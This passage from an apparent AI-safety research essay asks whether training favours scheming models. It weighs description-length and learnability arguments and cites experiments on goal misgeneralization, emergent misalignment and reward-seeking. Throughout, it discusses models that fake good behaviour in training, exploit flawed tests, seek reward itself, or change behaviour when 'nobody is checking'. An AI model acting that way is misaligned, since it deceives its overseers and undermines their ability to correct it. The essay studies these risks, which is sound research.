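Every nonzero weight contributes at least 1 to this sum, so a small sum means few nonzero weights. Recording the positions of N nonzero weights takes about N log₂ N bits, so the function has a program of about that length. Conversely, Musat shows how to store a program in the pattern of zero and nonzero weights almost as efficiently. So weight decay, which pushes toward small weights, also pushes toward short programs.

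However, this result is about the best possible network, which gradient descent may not find, just as it doesn't find the small network that computes a 10-sparse parity. Musat adds that the link to short programs probably doesn't extend to the full range of networks produced by drawing weights from a normal distribution and keeping the draws that fit the data.

A post called *Proof idea* sketches an argument that Bayesian learning on recurrent networks is equivalent to weighing all programs within some limit on length, running time and memory, and that gradient descent approximates this with less computation. *From SLT to AIT*, from the AI research company Goodfire, proves a weaker result. It shows that, for any setting of the weights that predicts well, a Bayesian learner's total error is at most the error of that setting, plus a small tolerance for each example, plus the number of bits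 needed to locate the setting among all possible weights.

That number of bits is still only conjectured to match the length of a program. According to the post, the conjecture probably fails for some kinds of network and remains open for transformers that write out their reasoning. Premise 1 would fail even if the conjecture were proved, because gradient descent does much worse than a Bayesian learner on hidden parities.

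### How much shorter is a schemer's goal?

Whether an average tendency is enough depends on how much shorter the schemer's goal is. Carlsmith starts by estimating how many parameters it takes to store a concept such as honesty. If a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to store at least 10,000 such concepts, each concept takes about a million parameters on average. A schemer that didn't store the concept of honesty would then save about a millionth of the network's parameters.

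To look honest in training, a schemer has to understand what its developers mean by honesty. The world model therefore contains that concept whether or not the model is a schemer, and the goal only has to point to it. Carlsmith supposes that the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts that could serve as goals. A 50-bit label is enough to tell them apart, so at one parameter per bit, pointing to an average concept takes at most 50 more parameters than pointing to the one with the shortest label. In a trillion-parameter network, that is at most one twenty-billionth of the total.

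It isn't clear that complicated concepts need longer pointers. Carlsmith compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. If the model stored its concepts in order of complexity, pleasure might be number 15 and wabi-sabi number 125,355, and their pointers would take 4 and 17 bits. Nobody knows whether networks store concepts in anything like this way. Carlsmith thinks the best version of the argument ignores how complex the concepts are. In that version, some concepts may be easier than others to turn into goals, for whatever reason, and schemers have more concepts to choose from.

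Hubinger would say that a pointer to the right thing needs more than a label. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees has a very short pointer to its mother, but that pointer fails if a human raises the duckling. A pointer that works in every case needs a longer description. This is a good reason to think the gap could exceed 50 bits for some goals. But the intended goal may be simple, as in Carlsmith's example of a model trained just to collect gold coins.

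Whether fifty parameters out of a trillion matter depends on how strict premise 1 is. If every extra bit halves a model's probability, 50 bits favor the schemer by 2⁵⁰ (about a million billion) to one. Hubinger says that a disadvantage of 10 bits might be fairly easy to overcome, that 10,000 bits could require a fundamental change in how we train models, and that we don't know which is closer to the truth.

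The evidence is against such a strict preference. In earlier examples, renaming the numbers in modular arithmetic or giving every input bit an arbitrary weight added hundreds or thousands of bits to a function's description without making the function slower to learn.

Without the strict preference, we can infer very little from a 50-bit difference. Fifty bits is about seven characters of Python, so using another programming language could reverse the difference. It is also too small for Musat's theorem, which has a margin of error of up to several bits per nonzero weight, or billions of bits for a large model. Even if training favors shorter descriptions on average, such a small difference is little help in predicting which goal it will produce. Similarly, taller people tend to be heavier, but knowing which of two people is a millimeter taller barely helps in guessing which is heavier.

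### The hydrogen prediction

Carlsmith also points out that if training selects strongly for simple goals and the path it takes doesn't matter, we should expect a strange result, a schemer with the simplest possible long-term goal. If that goal were "maximize hydrogen", the model would have it even if its training was all about gold coins and never involved hydrogen.

Carlsmith doubts this, and in most stories about schemers, their goals are related to their training. Training may make the concepts it uses often easier to turn into goals, but that would help the intended goal too, since training involves it constantly. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a more recent post about what shapes an AI's goals, likewise gives a reason to expect intended goals, which is that developers can write them down and train on them.

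Strong selection for simplicity would also give a schemer less reason to behave well in training. A schemer behaves well partly so that its goal survives, but if training keeps replacing goals with simpler ones, the goal won't survive anyway.

### Is the goal a separate part?

Premise 2 assumes that training could swap one goal for another without changing the rest of the model. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, doubt that networks work this way. Training a whole network for its task usually works better than assembling it from reusable parts, and a planner that could serve any goal would have to keep a lot of knowledge that it never needs for its actual goal.

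They also argue that a component that looks like a goal may not control what the system does. Their example is a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. If the system generates more plans, it finds ones that fool the classifier, such as having the staff clean the operating room forever and never operate, but it doesn't begin to plot against lawsuits.

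In the comments below Belrose and Pope's post, Carlsmith answers that explicit goals do explain some behavior. People buy a ticket to New York because they want to go there, and an AI could plan the same way. That seems right, but premise 2 also requires the schemer and the aligned model to differ only in their goals. Carlsmith is unsure about this, since a schemer also has to reason about why reward is useful to it and when to stop cooperating. If that reasoning takes even 50 extra parameters, it cancels the whole advantage that Carlsmith estimates.

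*The behavioral selection model* notes that simplicity arguments usually consider only the goal, not all the weights involved in pursuing it. It also says that one general motive may take fewer parameters than a set of narrow ones. But this favors a model that wants reward for its own sake as much as a schemer.

### Short code that takes long to run

Hubinger replies that the extra reasoning needed for scheming takes computation but doesn't make the model's description longer. The model can already plan, so each time it runs, it can work out that it should play along, and this reasoning doesn't have to be stored in the weights.

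A short program that runs for a long time can be complicated for a network, though. A program can run a loop a million times without getting longer. But an ordinary network passes its input through a fixed number of layers, each with its own weights, so a calculation with many consecutive steps takes up more of the network or doesn't fit at all. (Musat's theorem avoids this problem by using looped networks.) Belrose and Pope add that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of if-then reasoning hard to implement.

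Hubinger agrees that schemers are slower but doesn't expect this to protect us. In one experiment on translation, the smallest models that fit their training data did worst on new data, so developers have good reason to build models with spare computation. Scheming may also need only a couple of extra steps. And a language model that writes out its reasoning reuses the same weights for every word, much like a loop. The objection is therefore strongest for scheming that a model would have to work out in a single pass, without writing out its reasoning. In the same comments, Carlsmith considers the extra reasoning more important than the simpler goal.

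### Counting models

A related argument is based on the number of models rather than the length of their descriptions. Many more goals lead to scheming than to sincere good behavior, so we should expect training to produce a schemer unless we know of a reason it wouldn't.

Belrose and Pope show that the same reasoning would predict that networks never generalize. In one example, a network trained on 992 of the 100 million problems in four-digit addition generalized to new ones. A function chosen at random from those that fit the training problems would get a new one right about once in 19,999 tries, because there are 19,999 possible sums. Other researchers have deliberately trained networks that fit the data and fail on new inputs, but ordinary training avoids such networks.

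On hidden parities, however, ordinary training does produce a network that memorizes its training examples and fails on new inputs, as the counting argument would predict. The argument is therefore right about parity, though not about addition, and it gives no way to tell which case scheming resembles.

Carlsmith's reply concerns what we should believe when we know little about training. If Bob ate out in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, we can reasonably guess that he ate at a Chinese one. Learning that he went golfing last week, although the town has many more cinemas than golf courses, tells us little about where he ate. Similarly, the fact that networks generalize is evidence against scheming only if we can name a property that makes training favor networks that generalize and that schemers lack. If that property is simplicity, we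 are relying on the simplicity argument again.

Belrose and Pope suggest that the preference for low-frequency functions counts against scheming, since a schemer has to change its behavior sharply in response to subtle signs that it could get away with something. This is reasonable, but earlier sections showed that what counts as low-frequency depends on the features a network has. If a model already represents "nobody is checking", a sharp change in behavior could be a simple function of that feature.

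They also parody the simplicity argument by reasoning that training should favor overfitting, because an overfitted network can output a constant on everything outside its training set, and a constant is very simple. Carlsmith objects that fitting the training data and then switching to a constant isn't simple. This is correct if simplicity is measured by code length, because the program has to include the training answers as well as the constant.

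Hubinger, also commenting below the post, replies that one should count programs, not functions. Let *a* be the number of bits needed to specify the simplest aligned goal. Specifying a deceptive goal takes *l* bits to say that the model wants something in the long term, and *b* more to say what. If we write programs by flipping coins, we get the aligned goal with probability 2⁻ᵃ. We get some deceptive goal with probability 2⁻ˡ, because any values of the remaining *b* bits will do. With *a* = 40, *l* = 30 and *b* = 20, each deceptive goal takes 50 bits, 10 more than the aligned one, but deceptive goals together are about a thousand times as likely.

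This improves the argument, because premise 3 no longer requires any single deceptive goal to be shorter than the aligned one. But it also makes the argument depend even more on premise 1 in its strictest form. Belrose answers that there is no reason to expect results about random programs to carry over to neural networks. The parity results support Belrose. By the same calculation, training should have favored the 210-bit parity rule over the 100,000-bit table of training labels by a factor of about 2⁹⁹⁷⁹⁰.

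### What is refuted and what only loses support

The parity results refute premise 1 as a general law, along with any inference that training will find a model merely because it has the shortest description. They don't refute premise 3, and Carlsmith still thinks schemers can probably have somewhat simpler goals. The results remove one support for the argument's conclusion, but they don't show that the conclusion is false or that training avoids schemers.

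A fair objection is that parities and ciphers are unusually hard to learn, and a goal that reuses a concept the model already has may not resemble either. Goals with shorter descriptions might therefore still be somewhat more likely. But relying on this requires evidence about goals, and the experiments so far are about bits, numbers and images.

Carlsmith gives a reason why a network's bias toward simple patterns might not carry over to goals. The bias may help the network because patterns in the world tend to be simple. That explanation doesn't apply to goals, because there is no true goal for the network to find unless there are moral facts to discover.

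Optimistic arguments from simplicity have the same weakness. Hubinger guesses that models trained only to predict text won't be deceptive, mainly because prediction is a simple objective. If a short description doesn't make a goal likely, this reason for optimism loses support too. Belrose and Pope put the chance of scheming arising on its own at perhaps 0.1% or less, and the failure of premise 1 can't justify a figure that low.

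Hubinger's second argument for expecting schemers doesn't use description length. Early in training, a model picks up goals that only approximate what its developers want. Gradient descent could correct these goals one by one, or it could make them long-term, after which a model that understands its training would behave well in order to pursue them later. Hubinger thinks the second change is smaller and improves performance faster. That depends on which changes gradient descent can easily make, which the failure of premise 1 doesn't settle.

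## What changes if learnability replaces description length?

Training still has to produce some goal, even if description length doesn't determine which one. So we need to ask which goal this training process reaches first, given its starting model and data, and whether further training preserves that goal. Developers can change the answer by changing the data, even though this doesn't change the description length of any candidate goal.

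The starting model matters because nobody trains goals into random weights. A language model first learns to predict text (pretraining), and reinforcement learning comes afterward. The results on parities suggest four things to check about a candidate goal in that second stage:

- whether part of the goal already earns some reward, as the early terms of a staircase do
- whether the model already represents what the goal is about
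- how often training includes a situation where having the goal changes the reward
- how many new pieces have to come together before the reward rises.

### Three parts at once

A disposition might raise the reward only if three parts occur in the same attempt. If the starting model shows each part in one attempt in 1,000, independently of the others, all three occur together in one attempt in a billion.

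Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how many successes reinforcement learning needs in a small artificial world. Their models played puzzle games in which a familiar tool, such as the key to a chest, sometimes stops working for good, and the player should then switch to another tool. The training method compares several attempts at the same problem, so a group of attempts teaches the switch only if at least one of them switches and wins. About 35 such groups gave a run even odds of learning to switch. A standard run had 102,400 attempts, and in groups of four the toy disposition would do as follows:

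| Parts that pretraining makes common (present in half of all attempts) | Chance of all three in one attempt | Expected successful groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in a billion | 0.0001 |
| One | 1 in 2 million | 0.05 |
| Two | 1 in 4,000 | 26 |
| All three | 1 in 8 | about 10,600 |

The disposition's description is equally long in every row. The figure of 35 comes from one artificial world, so the table shows only how steeply the outcome depends on the start. The parts may not be independent, since text that contains one may well contain the others, and they would then appear together more often. If each part earned some reward alone, each would come up about 100 times in a run, even in the first row, and the network could learn them one after another.

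### Four candidate goals

Consider a language model that learns to write code by reinforcement learning, with automated tests determining the reward. It might want to give users what they asked for, which is the intended goal. It might want the tests to pass, a proxy that coincides with the intended goal as long as the tests are good. It might want reward itself, whatever earns it. Or it might want something unrelated in the long term, such as the hydrogen in Carlsmith's example, and write good code so that training leaves that goal alone. The entries below are rough judgments:

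| Goal | Does part of it earn reward? | Does the model already represent it? | How often does it matter in training? | New pieces needed at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What users ask for | Yes, half-working code may pass some tests | Yes, pretraining text is full of requests | On nearly every problem | Few |
| Passing the tests | Yes | Yes | On every problem | Few |
| Reward itself | Yes, if thinking about the grader helps on even one kind of problem | Yes, if the model has read about AI training | Mostly where the task doesn't make clear what the grader wants | A guess about the grader and a habit of acting on it |
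| Hydrogen in the long term | No, wanting hydrogen earns nothing by itself | It represents hydrogen, but probably not as its own aim | Rarely, if ever | The aim, an understanding of training, and a decision to play along |

A schemer does badly when judged by learnability. Under the simplicity argument, its short goal was an advantage, but shortness no longer counts, and no reward favors the long-term goal until the other pieces are in place. A huge number of goals could motivate scheming, but that doesn't make scheming easier to learn if the starting model almost never acts on any of them.

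But the same checks can raise the estimate. Pretraining text explains how AI training works and includes many stories about machines that hide their aims, so a model may start with two or three of the pieces. Training on long projects may reward long-term planning, which would leave less for the model to learn. And if the tests are flawed, a schemer will exploit them where a model with the intended goal might refuse, so the schemer gets more reward. A developer would have to look at the particular model and its training to know which way the estimate should move.

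### When the candidates behave alike

A more basic difficulty is that a model whose goal is hydrogen, but which behaves exactly like a model whose goal is to help, writes the same code and gets the same reward. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same behavior is optimal for both throughout training. It proves that training in such an environment may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere.

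The results on parities concern which function from inputs to outputs a network learns, so they can't by themselves rank two goals that lead to the same outputs on every training input. The closest evidence is the earlier example with a frozen bit, where a very wide network in effect ignored the input that never varied. If the feature "someone is checking" never varied in training, a network might likewise ignore it and behave well everywhere. This is a weak reason for optimism, because other networks in that experiment did use the frozen bit, and a language model works with learned features instead of raw bits.

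The behavioral selection model, which Mallen and Shlegeris described in December 2025, separates how well a motive does in training from everything else that makes it likely. It treats an AI's decisions as the product of many "cognitive patterns", computations that influence what the AI does, and asks which patterns cause behavior that increases their own influence. In the simplest version, actions affect reward, reward affects which patterns have influence in the deployed model, and that influence affects long-term outcomes. Three kinds of motive can then do equally well:

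- Fitness-seekers want reward, or the influence itself, or something closely connected to it.
- Schemers want a long-term outcome and need the influence to get it.
- Kludges are patchworks of narrower motives, such as passing tests and pleasing a reward model, that add up to the same behavior.

The intended goal does worse than these whenever a flawed reward pays for something the developers don't want.

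Mallen and Shlegeris use what they call implicit priors to choose among motives that do equally well. The previous section mentioned parameter counts, the number of possible goals and the developers' own descriptions. The priors also include the behavior that an AI imitates from pretraining, and speed, which favors motives that need less reasoning. Mallen and Shlegeris give no numbers for these priors, so their model has a place for evidence on learnability but doesn't show which of the equally successful motives is most likely.

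Mallen and Shlegeris also don't expect training to always find the best-rewarded motive. Many current AIs probably finish training without trying some of the ways to cheat, so training can't reinforce those. They compare the outcome to a draw from a Bayesian posterior, where a strong prior can outweigh a somewhat better fit. They add that their model won't be very useful if each change depends heavily on what the AI has already learned, and the staircase results are a reason to take this concern seriously.

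### How a small lead grows

When two motives earn the same reward, the one that is more common at the start can win for that reason alone. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a model that follows one of several patterns on each attempt, with probabilities that training adjusts. For two patterns a and b with the same reward,

rate of change of ln(pₐ / p_b) = (their reward − average reward) × (pₐ − p_b).

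If a starts out ahead of b, and some third pattern does worse than both, the right side is positive and a's lead keeps growing. Suppose that a model fails on 90% of attempts, succeeds out of a wish to help on 6%, and succeeds by scheming on 4%. Solving the equations shows that by the time it succeeds on 99% of attempts, it succeeds out of a wish to help on about 91% of all attempts and by scheming on less than 8%. Swapping the two starting shares swaps the final shares but leaves the reward curve unchanged.

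These are averages. Geodesic also simulated training on small random batches, where chance in the first few steps could decide which pattern took over.

But a motive that training reaches first may not last. In another of Geodesic's examples, honest attempts succeed on 80% of tasks and cheating always works. If cheating is rare enough at the start, the model first learns to be honest, then switches to cheating with enough further training. So a good start only delays the better-rewarded motive in this example, though it can decide the outcome when motives are equally rewarded. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* describes this as an opportunity, because developers may be able to influence why a model does something without giving up any reward.

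### Experiments on competing goals

Researchers have built many cases where more than one goal fits the training reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Getting the coin and reaching the end each take only a few words to describe, so the result depended on how often training distinguished them.

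Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem or a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Other agents earned reward for opening chests with keys, in training mazes that had twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with more keys than chests, these agents still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests. They expect an agent to pursue a proxy instead of the intended goal if the proxy uses features that the network learns more easily, or if the agent encounters the proxy more often.

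The choice of training problems can change which goal an agent learns. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) finds that agents trained mainly on levels where they fall furthest short of the best possible result are more likely to learn the intended goal than agents trained on random levels.

Researchers can set how often a language model shows each behavior before further training. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, fine-tuned a model with a billion weights to answer as one of two characters, each about half of the time. Alice answers questions labeled A and refuses those labeled B, while Bob does the reverse. Reinforcement learning on label A alone mostly shifted the model between these existing characters, so that it nearly always answered as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to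 63% on label A and fell from 40% to zero on label B, even though the questions were the same under both labels.

In another experiment, Barzdukas and colleagues fine-tuned a model on examples from three characters, which refuse all questions dated after 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively. The characters supplied 80%, 15% and 5% of the examples. Reinforcement learning on questions from 2025 rewards the 2025 and 2026 characters equally, since both answer them. The 2025 character, which had the larger starting share of the two, ended up producing 81% of responses. Further training on questions from 2026 raised the 2026 character's share to 96%, yet the model still answered no questions from 2027 correctly. A schemer that waits for the end of training could look the same from outside. But the researchers put these dispositions into the model by hand, so we can't infer from the experiment how likely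 they are to arise otherwise.

Pretraining sometimes supplies a disposition that the developers didn't expect. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on bad examples in one area starts to behave badly in others. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy*, fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions.

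Training a model to be bad only at medicine was hard. The researchers had to penalize changes to the model's answers in other areas. With this penalty, training produced up to 65% bad medical advice and no misaligned answers to the general questions. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the model became generally misaligned again. The general solution had a lower training loss than the narrow one, needed smaller changes to the weights, and lost less accuracy when they added noise to the weights.

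The general solution fits the training data better than the narrow one, so the two aren't tied. The general solution may also have the shorter description, since the narrow one needs the extra condition "if the question is medical". We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether learnability or description length decided the outcome. One of the researchers suggests in the comments that an imperfect version of the condition hurts performance whenever it misclassifies a medical question as non-medical. A commenter objects that models are very good at recognizing medical questions. Either way, the researchers don't yet know why pretraining gives models such an efficient representation of general misalignment.

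The effect may also be less stable than it looks. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a difference in response lengths largely explained why a few good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once. With the lengths equalized, the researchers could switch models back and forth between aligned and misaligned behavior.

Developers can try to influence the starting shares with documents. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic texts about the principles the models were meant to have, before fine-tuning them. In a toy example, one model's texts attributed a taste for certain cheeses to a concern for affordability, and another's attributed it to pro-American values. Both models then trained on the same conversations about cheese, and each generalized according to the value in its own texts.

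This may not survive heavy training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear after a model was trained on reasoning. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) finds that such documents help less when they only describe a desired behavior without demonstrating it.

### Reward itself as a goal

There is direct evidence that training can strengthen this candidate. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on opposite sets of invented documents. In one set, graders reward a certain coding style while someone else, such as the user, prefers the alternative. The other set reverses these preferences. The "grader gap" is the difference in how often the two copies use the style.

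The gap tended to grow during a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training, while the corresponding gaps between other authorities stayed small. The gap was 86 percentage points for a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flawed rewards, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. In a separate example, a model that had to produce a random odd number answered 4 after reading a stray note indicating that the grader rewarded even numbers.

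*Physics of RL* offers a reason why varied training might favor reward as a goal. In its mathematical model, a habit of thinking about reward can carry over between tasks. If this habit helps on average and transfers at least as well as task-specific skills, adding more kinds of task can make up for its low starting probability. Nobody has tested these assumptions on a real training run. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that several similar motives are at least about as plausible as wanting reward.

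### Is "learnable" just another name for whatever training produces?

If the only way to find out how learnable a goal is were to train a model and look, it would be empty to say that training produces the most learnable goal. Whether this objection works depends on the measure:

| Measure | Can we compute it in advance? | What it helps predict |
|---|---|---|
| Degree or leap of a known target function | Yes | Roughly how much training the function needs |
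| Share of training problems on which two stated goals earn different rewards | Yes | Whether training can tell the goals apart |
| How often the starting model tries an action and succeeds | Yes | Whether reinforcement learning will pick it up |
| How well a habit transfers between tasks | Partly, from smaller runs | Whether a general motive beats several narrow ones |
| Loss, size and stability of two competing solutions | No, we have to train both | Which solution further training will keep |
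| How often the starting model acts from a given motive | Not reliably | Which of several equally rewarded motives wins |

The count of successful groups is the best example of a measure that could have turned out wrong. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues compute it from the starting model before reinforcement learning begins. When the starting model had seen the right switch in one of every 23 relevant decisions, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned it. When it had seen the switch in only one of every 232, no run did. Based on the count, the rarer switch was still learnable but needed more attempts. With four or eight times as many attempts, 15 of 20 runs learned it, compared with the 15.1 predicted from the count.

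The 15.1 figure is better read as a measure of fit than as a forecast, because it comes from a curve, with a threshold of 35, that they fitted to all 400 of their main runs. Some changes to the training method also doubled or tripled the threshold, and their models had at most 85 million weights. But a single curve, based on a count made before training, fitted runs with very different budgets and group sizes, which couldn't have happened if learnability were just another name for the outcome.

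Measurements on the starting model can help predict emergent misalignment too. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on the test questions, recorded before the narrow fine-tuning, could predict its alignment scores afterward. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) reports that misalignment spreads further from tasks the model had already learned well.

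But success rates before training don't fully predict performance after it. In *RL Starts before RL* (2026), two starting models had nearly the same chance of solving a problem within any given number of tries, but after reinforcement learning they averaged 51.90 and 59.18 on the benchmarks. One had first answered problems and learned from a teacher model's judgments of those answers, which changed it in ways that its success rate didn't reflect.

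For scheming, we need the last row of the table. Sampling from a starting model shows its behavior but not its motive, and models that earn the same reward for different reasons differ only in motive. Højmark and colleagues' method gets closer to the motive by changing what the model believes and testing whether its behavior changes to match, and researchers could apply it before reinforcement learning starts. But Højmark and colleagues deliberately don't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else, so a schemer could also have a large grader gap. Nobody has measured how often a real starting model combines the three pieces the hydrogen goal needs, so the first column of the toy calculation remains a guess.
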